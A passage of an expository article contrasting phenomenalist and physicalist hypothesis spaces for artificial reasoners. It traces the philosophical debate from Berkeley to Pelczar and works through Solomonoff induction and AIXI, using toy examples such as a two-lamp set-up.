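# Phenomenalist and physicalist hypothesis spaces for artificial reasoners

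## Two things a reasoner's hypotheses can be about

An artificial reasoner is a program that learns about its surroundings by assigning probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updating them as data arrive. Its designer must choose what the hypotheses describe. A phenomenalist hypothesis predicts only the reasoner's own inputs, such as the next frame from its camera. A physicalist hypothesis describes a world of objects and laws in which the reasoner is one of the objects and its inputs follow from what happens in that world. Both can predict the same inputs equally well, but a physicalist hypothesis also covers things that never reach the camera, so a designer can use it to state goals about those things.

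### Hypotheses, priors and Bayes' rule

In probability theory, a hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of the hypothesis that a coin is fair, which assigns a probability of 1/32 to the run heads, tails, tails, tails, heads and to every other run of five tosses. A reasoner's hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses to which it gives a probability above zero. Learning can't add a hypothesis to this space, because it multiplies the probability the hypothesis already has, and multiplying zero always gives zero.

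The prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to its hypotheses before seeing any data. Someone who takes a coin from a shop till might start by assigning 0.99 to "fair" and 0.01 to "two-headed". People have long disagreed about where such numbers should come from. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the term "Bayesian establishment view" for the position that rationality requires coherent probabilities and a fixed way of updating them, but doesn't constrain the prior. On this view, the prior expresses the reasoner's assumptions, which can't be justified absolutely.

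Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) is the probability of the data under H, and P(D) is the average of P(D | H) over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. A reasoner can apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the new symbol's probability under that hypothesis, then dividing by the total so that the weights again sum to one.

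Data shift weight between two hypotheses only when the hypotheses gave those data different probabilities. For example, a reasoner might start with a weight of 1/2 on each of two hypotheses about a string of 0s and 1s. The fair-coin hypothesis always gives 1 a probability of 1/2. Laplace's rule of succession, after M ones and N zeros, gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next symbol is 1. If the string begins 1, 1, 1, both hypotheses give the first symbol a probability of 1/2, so the weights don't change. Laplace's rule gives the second symbol 2/3 and the coin gives it 1/2, so the weights become 4/7 for Laplace's rule and 3/7 for the coin. Laplace's rule gives the third symbol 3/4 and the coin again gives it 1/2, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/3.

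### Observation streams and histories

The observation stream is the sequence of inputs that the agent receives, one per time step. A thermostat's might be 19, 19, 20. Arbital's example is a robot whose webcam delivers 60 frames a second, each 1920 by 1080 pixels in 32-bit colour. Each frame is a single number about 66 million bits long, and a hypothesis has to give a probability to every possible next frame. No physical computer could store a table of these probabilities, but they give "what the robot expects to see" an exact meaning even when nobody can calculate them.

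A robot also acts, and what it sees depends on what it does, so its hypotheses assign probabilities to observations given its actions. The history records both in order, for example "pressed red, saw 1, pressed green, saw 1." *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) pairs each action with a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis about the environment is a function that takes the actions so far and returns the probability of the percepts so far.

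### Description length

Many priors in this field favour simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter description lengths. The description length of something, written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. A one-line program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, so that sequence has a short description. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the results themselves.

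By this measure, a part can be far more complex than the whole. As Arbital points out, a program that prints every possible book is very short, while a program that prints one particular book has to contain enough information to identify it. Similarly, if the digits of pi are as evenly mixed as mathematicians suspect, *Hamlet* occurs somewhere among them, but the number giving its starting position is about as long as the play.

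The usual prior gives a hypothesis of length K bits a weight of 2^(-K), so each extra bit halves the weight. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, supports this penalty by pointing out that there are 2^N explanations of length N bits, so any particular long explanation should have less probability than a short one. However, description length depends on the programming language, and two languages can rank a pair of short hypotheses differently.

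### Phenomenalist and physicalist hypotheses

A phenomenalist hypothesis predicts only the agent's observations, given its actions. Before a reasoner with only such hypotheses can answer an ordinary question, someone has to translate it into a question about inputs. For example, Arbital translates the question of whether Canada will invade the United States into how likely a person is to see, within the next 300 million seconds (about nine and a half years), a news page with a headline announcing the invasion, given all their sensory input since birth. This translation is workable but not quite faithful, because an invasion that the press suppressed would count as no invasion.

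A physicalist hypothesis describes a world that contains the agent, including parts the agent never observes. To predict the agent's input, it also needs an observation map, which gives what the agent observes when the world is in a given state. Much of the literature calls this map a bridge rule. For example, if the hypothesis is that a room is at 20 degrees Celsius, the map must include the thermometer's scale to predict that the display will show 68 in Fahrenheit. Observations test the hypothesized world and the map together, because a reading of 68 fits both a mild room with a Fahrenheit thermometer and a dangerously hot one with a Celsius thermometer. The map also has its own description length. It has to specify which part of the world is the agent's sensor, and this may take more information than specifying the laws of the world.

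A single formula can serve as either kind of hypothesis. An Arbital dialogue describes a barrel that starts with ten white balls and ten green ones. After M white and N green draws, the chance that the next ball is white is (10 − M)/(20 − M − N). One speaker concludes that there is no sharp border between rules for predicting the world and rules for how the world behaves. The other objects that a map is not a territory, which seems right. After four white draws and no green ones, the formula and the hypothesis that there really is a barrel both give 6/16 for white. But the barrel hypothesis also implies that six white and ten green balls are still inside, even if nobody draws again and the formula has nothing left to predict.

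Programs also blur the distinction, since a program may predict a stream by simulating an entire universe. Commenters on *Solomonoff's solipsism*, an online post, argued that people must distinguish the predicted sequence from the model that produces it. One gave the example of a hypothesis that describes an eternal universe with simple laws but predicts that the inputs will soon stop because the camera is about to fail. This fairly describes what happens inside a program, but a prior over observation streams assigns probability only to the program's output. Two programs that simulate different universes but print the same stream under every course of action therefore count as one phenomenalist hypothesis.

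Calling a hypothesis phenomenalist or physicalist does not commit anyone to a doctrine about the mind. Philosophical phenomenalism holds that statements about objects reduce to statements about actual and possible experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) defines physicalism as the thesis that everything is physical. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap brought the word into philosophy in the 1930s, and readers often credit them with the claim that every statement means the same as some physical statement. A physicalist hypothesis is only a description of a world, and it may well be false. A description of a world with lamps, walls and immaterial souls would qualify, so long as that world contained the agent and things out of the agent's sight. Likewise, a materialist can build a reasoner whose hypotheses are all phenomenalist.

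Some researchers want more than a reasoner with hypotheses about unseen objects. Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, aims for one that treats itself, its data and its own conclusions as reducible to the physical things it posits, which is closer to the philosophers' thesis.

### Two lamps

A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of hypothesis. An agent has a red button, a green button and a sensor that reads lamp A. Lamp B is behind a wall, where the agent never sees it. Pressing either button briefly lights lamp A. The red button also lights lamp B in world 1, and the green button does so in world 2.

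| Action | Sensor reading, both worlds | Lamp B in world 1 | Lamp B in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | 1 | on | off |
| Press green | 1 | off | on |
| Press nothing | 0 | off | off |

In both worlds, the observation map reports 1 when lamp A is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the full description, including the map, takes 10 bits for world 1 and 12 bits for world 2. Their weights are then 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of world 1. Real descriptions would be far longer, but only the two-bit difference affects the odds. If these are the only two hypotheses left, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

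By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. When the agent presses red and reads 1, that reading has probability 1 in both worlds, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The ratio is also 1 for a green press or a step with no press, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million steps. A faulty sensor would not help the agent tell the worlds apart either. If it misreads lamp A one time in a hundred, each correct reading has probability 0.99 in both worlds, and the ratio is still 1.

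This is consistent with the theorems about Bayesian learning. Sterkenburg gives the standard result that if a reasoner mixes a countable set of hypotheses and one of them is true, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The theorem concerns predictions of the next sensor reading, which here are perfect from the start, so it holds even though the agent never finds out what happens behind the wall.

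A physicalist hypothesis space contains two hypotheses about this set-up, while a phenomenalist space contains only one, that the sensor reads 1 after a press and 0 otherwise. The phenomenalist hypothesis doesn't mention lamp B, so the agent has nothing to assign the probability of 0.8 to. Some readers may prefer this simplicity, because the physicalist agent's probability comes entirely from the choice of prior and no experience will ever correct it. The omission becomes a problem when somebody wants lamp B on, because the agent then has to choose a button with no hypothesis about the lamp.

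Only a change to the set-up could shift the odds. If the agent could cut a window in the wall and point a second sensor through it, one press of the red button would settle the question, but the example rules out the window and therefore any test. A physicalist reasoner can represent the plan as a way to find out about a lamp that was there all along. A phenomenalist reasoner can also represent it, as actions that lead to new kinds of input, but its hypotheses must already make different predictions about those inputs.

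### Where the question came from

This form of the question dates from work done between 2013 and 2015 at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Rob Bensinger, drawing on ideas of Yudkowsky's, wrote five posts about what they named naturalized induction, the problem of how a reasoner can learn about a world that contains it. The posts' main targets were Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting a stream of data by weighing every program that could generate it, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent built on the same kind of prior. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger complains that such predictors treat the world as "a sort of qualia factory", a machine that produces experiences for them. Wyeth and Hutter report that AIXI is commonly compared to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons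 but does not think the game is running their mind.

Soares tried in his 2015 report to state the problem as exactly as Solomonoff had stated his own, and found three open questions. The first is which environments a given algorithm could find itself in, since almost no program contains a copy of it. The second is how to score the algorithm's learning, since it might build new sensors or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict. The third is what prior to put over "possible realities", since nobody can be sure that present physics is even roughly right.

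Yudkowsky's dialogue on Arbital includes both the complaint and the best short answer to it. One speaker wants a simple program that contains her, rather than one that sends her observations from outside. The other replies that if her way of thinking predicts better, Solomonoff induction will soon favour programs that use it, after only a bounded number of errors. This is a strong defence of Solomonoff induction's predictions, but it does not address the case of the two lamps, where the predictions were not in question. Research on agents inside their environments has continued. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles, and Wyeth and Hutter have proved results about versions of AIXI that model their own actions as well as their percepts.

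The two lamps illustrate the decisions a designer faces, in rough order. The first decision, about content, is whether the hypothesis space should distinguish world 1 from world 2 at all. If it should, the designer needs a prior and has to justify the two bits that make one world four times as probable as the other. The designer then considers whether the choice of space ever changes the agent's predictions, which it does not here. The next decision is about values, since a goal about lamp B requires a hypothesis that mentions lamp B. The designer then has to implement all this in a system that learns from data, perhaps with a training signal from the sensor alone. The last decision is how to test the result, because an agent that has learned about lamp B and one that has learned only about its sensor can make the same correct predictions on every trial.

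## Can statements about the world be replaced by statements about experience?

If every statement about the world had an equivalent statement about experience, a designer would lose nothing by giving an agent only phenomenalist hypotheses. "Lamp B is on" would then be shorthand for some long statement about sensor readings, and the agent could give it a probability. Philosophers from George Berkeley in 1710 to the empiricists of the 1940s tried to explain objects in terms of experience. The most ambitious looked for exact translations but never produced an accepted one for even a simple sentence about a table. A weaker form of their view survives and is closer to what a predicting program does.

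### Objects that nobody is looking at

In his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley considered the table in his study. When he says that the table exists, he means that he sees and feels it. When he is out of the study, he means either that he would perceive it if he were there, or that some other mind perceives it now. Berkeley could always give the second answer, because he believed that God perceives everything. Later phenomenalists did not appeal to God and kept the first answer, which turns "the table exists" into a conditional: if someone were in the study, they would have table-like experiences.

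Mill (1865), in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, built an account of matter from such conditionals. He saw a piece of white paper on a table and went into another room. He no longer had the sensation, but he believed that he would have it again if he went back, and that this had been true the whole time he was away. He held that people mean nothing more than this when they say the paper is still there, and he defined matter as a "Permanent Possibility of Sensation". His belief in Calcutta was likewise a belief about what he would see if he were suddenly transported to the banks of the Hoogly, and he thought this belief would still be true if every inhabitant died.

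Mill's possibilities of sensation come in groups, so seeing the paper is a sign that he could also touch it. They also change when nobody is watching, as when a fire goes out while the household sleeps and a possibility of warmth ends. Mill thinks the possibilities seem to belong to a world outside everyone because different people share them, even though they don't share sensations.

Many people feel that something further must lie behind the possibilities and cause them. Mill explained this feeling as a habit: people know that each sensation differs from other things, so they easily imagine something that differs from all sensations together. But explaining a habit doesn't show that it leads to error. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and matter* points out that one could still infer an external cause as the best explanation of experience, and that Mill had to reject all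 such inferences. His conditionals proved a more serious weakness because they mention physical things. "If I go back into the room" mentions a room, so it is not yet a statement about sensation alone.

### Russell and Carnap build objects from appearances

Russell (1914), in *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics*, described the task as solving a set of equations. Sense-data are what a person is directly aware of, such as sounds and patches of colour. Physics supplies an observation map, which gives sense-data as functions of physical objects. For example, when certain waves reach the eye, the person sees a certain colour. But people infer the waves from the colours, so Russell wanted to reverse the map and define physical objects as functions of sense-data.

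Russell modelled his approach on mathematics. Mathematicians had once inferred that irrational numbers must exist as the limits of certain series of fractions. They later defined each irrational number as a class of fractions, so they no longer had to infer that it existed. A table looks rectangular to one person and seems to have two acute and two obtuse angles to another. Russell likewise identified the table with the whole class of its appearances, including "sensibilia", the appearances it presents at places where nobody is looking.

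Russell defined locations by a similar method. He took all the points of view from which a penny looks circular and arranged them in a line by how large the penny looks. Other views of the penny give other lines, and all the lines meet at one place, which he defined as the place where the penny is. "The penny is on the table" would then be a statement about how two sets of appearances vary from one point of view to another.

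For this construction, Russell had to assume other people's sense-data and the sensibilia as well as his own experience, though he hoped eventually to do without both. In *Phenomenalism*, Broad (1915) remarked that nobody yet claimed to have worked out a phenomenalist philosophy of science in detail. Decades later, Russell recalled in *My Philosophical Development* that he had given up the attempt because he had concluded that physical objects are not structures of things anyone has actually experienced.

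Rudolf Carnap made the most detailed attempt to replace statements about the world with statements about experience in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), or the *Aufbau*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau*, by Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus, explains the construction. Carnap started with "elementary experiences", each of which is everything a person experiences at one moment, and a single relation between them, the person's recollection that one is similar to another in some respect. From this relation he defined classes that stand for qualities, such as a shade of red, and then grouped the qualities into senses. He picked out sight as the only sense with five dimensions, two for position in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness. This step fails because any finite collection has dimension zero under the standard definition of dimension that Carnap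 assumed, so sight doesn't stand out. Leitgeb has since proposed a repair that changes both the definition and the starting point.

At the next stage, Carnap planned to project colours outward along lines of sight and assign them to points in four-dimensional space-time. Many assignments would fit the same experiences, so he added rules for choosing among them. For example, colours should change as slowly as possible and move along paths that curve as little as possible. A visible thing such as a table is then a class of neighbouring points whose colours stay fairly stable. The rules may also require colours at points that nobody sees, such as those on the table's underside. In the last step, numerical physical quantities replace colours.

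Carnap started from experience so that the order of his definitions would match the order in which people come to know things. He noted in the same book that a system could start from particles or space-time points instead, and that a physical basis would be best for stating the laws of science. He expected every such system to be able to express all of science, but his critics denied that the system based on experience could.

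### Quine's objections, and a problem with "if"

W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that Carnap's translation fails for statements about physical space. Carnap's rules determine which statements of the form "quality q is at point x, y, z, t" a person should accept, given all their experience so far. But the rules don't define "is at", so they can't be used to replace the phrase with words about experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leitgeb and Carus suggest that Carnap could have defined the assignment of colours as the one function that satisfies his rules. This works only if there is exactly one such function. If two assignments satisfied the rules equally well and gave the underside of the table different colours, "the table is brown underneath" would have no definite translation.

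Quine also made a broader objection, now called holism: we test beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. Someone who expects to see a table and sees nothing can give up the belief in the table, or decide that the light is off or that their eyes are failing. So no experience can be assigned to the statement about the table alone. Carnap's own method has this feature too, because a new experience can change the best assignment of colours everywhere, including at points the person saw years ago.

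Carnap himself had found another gap in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), where he concluded that observation terms alone can't define a disposition such as solubility. In the logic he was using, "if it is in water, it dissolves" is true of anything that never goes into water, so a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water would count as soluble. The same logic makes "if someone is in the study, they see a table" true of every study that stays empty. A phenomenalist therefore needs a stronger "if", about what someone would see if they were in the study, and has to explain what makes such a statement true without mentioning the table.

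### Chisholm's doorknob

Most philosophers thought that Roderick Chisholm's *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948) settled the matter. Chisholm's target was C. I. Lewis, who held that "There is a doorknob in front of me" entails a conditional about experience: if I seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach out and grasp it, then in all probability I will feel one. (One statement entails another if the first can't be true while the second is false.) Bolender (1998), in *Factual Phenomenalism*, sets out the argument, which has five steps:

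1. If the doorknob statement entails the conditional, it does so whatever else is true.
2. Suppose that the speaker is paralysed but has hallucinations of moving their arms and hands.
3. There can still be a doorknob in front of the speaker, who can still seem to see it and seem to reach for it.
4. The speaker is nevertheless unlikely to feel a doorknob, so the conditional is false.
5. The doorknob statement is true and the conditional is false, so the first doesn't entail the second.

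The surroundings can cause the same problem. "The only book in front of me is red" doesn't entail that I will probably see red, because the book may be under a strong blue light. A phenomenalist might respond by translating "The only book in front of me is red and under white light" instead. But every such repair adds another physical condition to translate into experience. In this case the condition is "under white light", and whether a light looks white depends in turn on the observer and the surroundings.

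Lewis replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). The words "in all probability" offer a possible defence, since new evidence can lower a probability without showing that the earlier figure was wrong. Suppose that one person in a thousand has the paralysis and the hallucinations, that these people never feel the doorknob, and that everyone else always does. Given only that there is a doorknob and that a person seems to reach for it, the probability of feeling it is 0.999. Given the paralysis as well, it is 0. Both figures are correct, but the 0.999 depends on how common the condition is, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "doorknob". On a hospital ward where half the patients have the condition, the figure is 0.5, although the doorknob is just as real. The defence therefore preserves a useful rule for predicting experience,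 but that rule is not a translation of the statement about the doorknob.

### Where the regularities come from

A phenomenalist could appeal to general regularities in experience instead of translating statements one by one. Wilfrid Sellars criticised this approach in "Phenomenalism", a chapter of *Science, Perception and Reality* (1963). People learn, for example, that whenever they seem to enter their study and turn left, they seem to see a table. But this regularity holds only because there is a table in the study, the light works and their eyes are normal, and it ends when somebody sells the table. To say when it will hold, one must describe the person and the room in physical terms. Sellars concluded that the phenomenalist has no independent laws connecting experiences with one another, and so has nothing to support the conditionals.

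Mill had already accepted part of this. He agreed that very few constant sequences connect one actual sensation with another, and said that the laws of nature connect groups of possibilities. Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, similarly holds that some potentials for experience explain others, but that nothing underlies the potentials themselves. A wine glass can shatter because of how its atoms are arranged, but as far as anyone knows, an atom's potential to decay has no further basis, and Pelczar thinks potentials for experience are like the atom's. One of the standard objections to phenomenalism listed by PhilPapers is that something must make the conditionals true, or else experience would be chaotic. Pelczar's position is consistent, but it leaves a great deal unexplained because it has to treat the overall order of possible experience as a basic fact.

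### The protocol-sentence debate

Carnap and Otto Neurath moved to a physical language well before Chisholm and Sellars wrote. Both belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who argued in the early 1930s about "protocol sentences", the records of observation that scientists use to test theories. Carnap at first took these to be reports of immediate experience. But if such a report concerns only private experience, it is hard to see how anyone else could use it to test a theory. In 1932 Carnap proposed that a physical language could express every statement in science, including protocol sentences, which would describe the state of the observer's body.

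Neurath rejected any private starting point. His sample protocol, published the same year, records that at 3:17 Otto reported having said to himself at 3:16 that at 3:15 there was a table in the room, which Otto perceived. The sentence refers to a person, a table and clock times, and scientists may reject it like any other if it conflicts with the rest of what they accept. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it into dry dock.

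Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, objected in 1934 that if scientists need only a consistent set of sentences, a consistent fairy tale is as good as physics. Carl Hempel replied in 1935 that the right protocols are the ones scientists actually adopt. This excludes the fairy tale, but it doesn't explain why those scientists' reports deserve trust, which was Schlick's concern. Carnap saw his dispute with Neurath as a choice between two workable ways of setting up a language.

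### Phenomenalism without translation

Bolender argues that Chisholm refuted only the claim about translation. He points out that materialists had a similar problem. They had hoped to equate pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres, until Hilary Putnam suggested that creatures or machines without those fibres might also feel pain. Many then fell back on supervenience, the claim that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Bolender proposes the reverse, that any two possible worlds with the same "sensory Book" are also physically the same. A world's sensory Book is the set of all truths about experience in it, including truths about what people would experience if they had certain other experiences. His claim does not require each physical sentence to have its own translation into sentences about experience.

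Bolender thinks that only the complete Book is enough. He imagines a voice from nowhere that correctly predicts many bizarre experiences, such as opening people's heads and finding hamsters at tiny control panels. The voice then announces that no physical object has ever existed. Someone who had come to trust it would have reason to doubt that even the telephone they saw years before existed. Bolender thus accepts much of Quine's holism, since on his view the facts about one telephone can depend on everything that anyone does or could experience.

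The obvious counterexample to the claim would be two worlds that match in experience but differ physically. Pelczar, who defends a similar claim, considers a world that looks exactly like ours but where water has no molecules. He replies that scientists there could get our laboratory results only through a deceiver, a special law of nature or an enormous run of accidents. Without one of these, they would have different experiences, so the two worlds differ in their potentials for experience. But if the experiences that people would have under different laws of nature also count, almost any physical difference becomes a difference in potential experience, and it is hard to see what could refute the claim.

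Pelczar says that if no possible observation could favour one theory over another, the two describe the same physical world, even if one posits "zeta particles" and the other "omega waves". He compares them to two map projections of the Earth. He notes that physicists took this attitude to matrix mechanics and wave mechanics once John von Neumann had proved them equivalent.

### From sentences to streams

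A machine's phenomenalist hypothesis resembles Bolender's Book more than Carnap's system of definitions. It predicts whole streams of observations and never has to express "there is a doorknob here" by itself. Chisholm's objection therefore doesn't prevent a program from predicting. If a robot's hand sometimes loses its connection, the program can track both the connection and the doorknob and predict the right reading in each case. The objection is a problem for a designer who tries to define "there is a doorknob here" as a list of inputs, because a broken hand or odd light can make those inputs an unreliable sign of the doorknob. It also shows that an observation map must account for the sensor's condition.

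The two views of protocol sentences correspond to two ways of treating a robot's data. A phenomenalist reasoner receives a 1 and takes it as given. A physicalist reasoner can treat the same input the way Neurath treated Otto's report. It can regard the input as an event in which a particular sensor returned a 1 at 3:15, and assign some probability to the sensor having failed.

However, the machine's Book covers much less than the philosophers' Book. Bolender and Pelczar count experiences that an observer could have anywhere, including behind the wall in the two-lamp example, so their Books for world 1 and world 2 differ. The machine's Book covers only what one agent's actions can lead it to observe, which is the same in both worlds. Pelczar's argument about zeta particles and omega waves doesn't show that the two worlds are the same, because an observer behind the wall could tell them apart.

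A designer might fill the gap by adding predictions for an imaginary second sensor that reads lamp B. The agent could then assign the probability of 0.8 to one of these predictions. But none of the agent's actions produces a reading from this sensor, so the designer has to specify what the sensor would read by saying that it is behind the wall, points at the lamp and works normally. That requires describing the room, as Sellars argued about the study.

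## A prior over observation streams: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A phenomenalist reasoner needs a prior over all the streams its sensors might deliver. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. Solomonoff induction is prediction using this prior, and its total error is limited on any stream that a computer could generate. Hutter's AIXI extends it to an agent that acts. Neither can run on a real computer, but their definitions are exact enough to show where the restriction to observations makes a difference.

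### Random programs

The Solomonoff prior, written M, comes from a thought experiment in which a computer is fed random bits and prints output. The computer is a monotone Turing machine, an idealised machine that reads its program from left to right and can't erase bits it has printed. A universal monotone machine can simulate every other monotone machine. It reads a description of the other machine, coded to mark where the description ends, then treats the remaining bits as that machine's input.

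If coin tosses supply the bits, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(-ℓ). M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal for x if the machine would not print x without the program's last bit. This condition prevents us from counting a 4-bit program again when ten irrelevant bits follow it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that the formula favours short programs even though it treats all inputs of the same length as equally likely. Of all 10-bit inputs, 64 begin with any given 4-bit program, but only 4 begin with any given 8-bit program.

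M also covers streams generated by chance. For example, a program that copies the rest of its random input to the output produces the stream of a fair coin. More generally, M equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below (by a series of rising estimates), each with the usual weight of 2^(-K).

### An update by hand

Suppose a toy machine has only four programs and prints nothing until it has read a whole program. The last column gives each program's share of their combined weight.

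| Program | Length | Output | Starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 bits | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 8/15 |
| Alternator | 4 bits | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 4/15 |
| Blip | 5 bits | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 2/15 |
| Simulator | 6 bits | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, found by simulating a lamp on a timer | 1/15 |

The probability of the next symbol is M(past followed by that symbol) divided by M(past). All four programs print 0 first, so a first reading of 0 changes nothing. The second reading is 1, which had a probability of 7/15. It eliminates Zeros and leaves the other three with shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. They all print 0 next, so the third reading changes nothing either. Alternator and Simulator then both print 1, so a fourth reading of 1 has a probability of 5/7. That reading eliminates Blip and leaves Alternator with 4/5 and Simulator with 1/5. These shares will never change, because the two programs print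 the same stream.

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs. For every finite string, some of them contain that string and print it, so M gives every finite string a probability above zero.

### The bound on total error

Suppose that some program of ℓ bits prints the true stream. It contributes 2^(-ℓ) to M for every initial segment of the stream, so the probability that M gives to the stream so far never falls below 2^(-ℓ). That probability is also the product of M's successive predictions. For any probability q above zero, 1 − q is at most −ln q, so adding up the shortfalls gives

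Σ (1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)) ≤ ℓ ln 2

For a 100-bit program, the shortfalls add up to at most about 69, even over an infinite stream, and M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. In the toy example, the shortfalls are 8/15 and 2/7, about 0.82 in total. The bound is ln 3, or about 1.10, because Alternator and Simulator together started with a third of the weight.

Solomonoff proved a more general theorem in 1978. If the stream comes from any computable probability distribution μ, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's predictions and μ's is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. M's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

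A specialized predictor can still outperform M. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that only prints zeros, which has no loss on the all-zeros stream, while M always has some. But M's extra loss, in bits, is at most the specialized predictor's description length.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. After n ones in a row, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(-K(n)) to the next bit being 0. A 0 is therefore more probable after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. A separate bound on future errors takes account of what the reasoner has already seen. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a stream that repeats an image that takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is proportional to that million bits, but once the image has appeared, the bound on the remaining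 errors is small, because a short program can print the image again.

### AIXI

To turn the predictor into an agent, Hutter let the programs read actions. At each step the agent sends an action a and receives a percept e, which includes a reward r. A program must print each percept before it reads any later action. The prior over percepts, given actions, is then

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ

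At step t, with m as the last step that counts, AIXI chooses the action aₜ that achieves the first maximum in this expression, which Wyeth and Hutter give in an equivalent form:

max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Each Σ sums over the possible percepts, and each max picks the best action given everything up to that point. The past actions and percepts stay fixed, so programs whose output doesn't match the past percepts contribute nothing.

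The alternation of sums and maxima gives AIXI a reason to experiment. Suppose two programs remain, one of them one bit shorter, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Under both, pressing a red button gives a reward of 1. Pressing a green button gives 0 under the shorter program and 2 under the longer one. With one step left, the expected reward is 1 for red and 2/3 for green, so AIXI presses red. With three steps left, pressing red throughout gives a total of 3. Pressing green first gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 if the longer program is right and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 if the shorter one is, for an average of 10/3. AIXI therefore presses green first to learn which program is right.

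### Where the restriction to observations enters

A program affects M and ξ only through its length and its output. In the toy example, Alternator and Simulator contribute 4/64 and 1/64 to M(0101), and every later prediction uses only their sum, 5/64. If a designer replaced Simulator with another six-bit program that printed the same stream by simulating a pendulum, no prediction would change. AIXI's choices wouldn't change either, because its expression uses nothing else about a program.

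M doesn't even determine how much probability each hypothesis has. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, gives an example with three hypotheses, one of which is an equal mixture of the other two. Giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 produces the same predictions as giving the other two 1/2 each and leaving out the mixture. So the pendulum's probability under M depends on how one chooses to write M as a sum.

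Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, arguing that for making decisions "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance". This is true of AIXI because its rewards are part of its percepts, a restriction critics call preference solipsism. It would not be true of an agent meant to switch on lamp B.

### Can a program be a world model?

The main reply is that the programs given the most weight will themselves describe the world. A short program can't list all the frames from a robot's camera. But the frames follow from physical laws that may have a short description, so a good way to compress them is to simulate the universe and print what one camera in it records. Lang describes such a hypothesis as a simulation of the universe together with the observer's location in time and space. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*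 (2021), a repost of the Arbital dialogue, suggests reading the whole method as one in which the reasoner considers every program that might be running its environment, updates on its inputs, and returns a probability for each program.

The reply is plausible for rich streams, but it doesn't work for the two lamps, because lamp B adds bits to a program without improving its predictions. In that example, worlds 1 and 2 took 10 and 12 bits to describe. A program that leaves out lamp B and just prints 1 after a press and 0 otherwise might take 5 bits. Its weight and those of worlds 1 and 2 are then in the ratio 128 : 4 : 1, so it has about 96 per cent of the total.

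With a richer stream, the shortest program could include lamp B. If it simulates every atom in the building, it also simulates the space behind the wall, and leaving out lamp B would take extra code. AIXI would still have no way to use the simulated lamp. A designer could add a rule that finds lamp B in the program's memory and reads its state. The agent would then need to distinguish programs that print the same stream but represent the lamp differently, so its hypothesis space would no longer be phenomenalist. The designer would also need to justify the relative weights of those programs.

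### The specialists' answer to Bensinger

Three anonymous specialists on AIXI responded to Bensinger's criticisms. One argued that AIXI only needs to learn how its observations and rewards depend on its earlier observations and actions, which it does. The specialist added that AIXI doesn't need to understand its own workings, and that no agent, humans included, fully understands its own.

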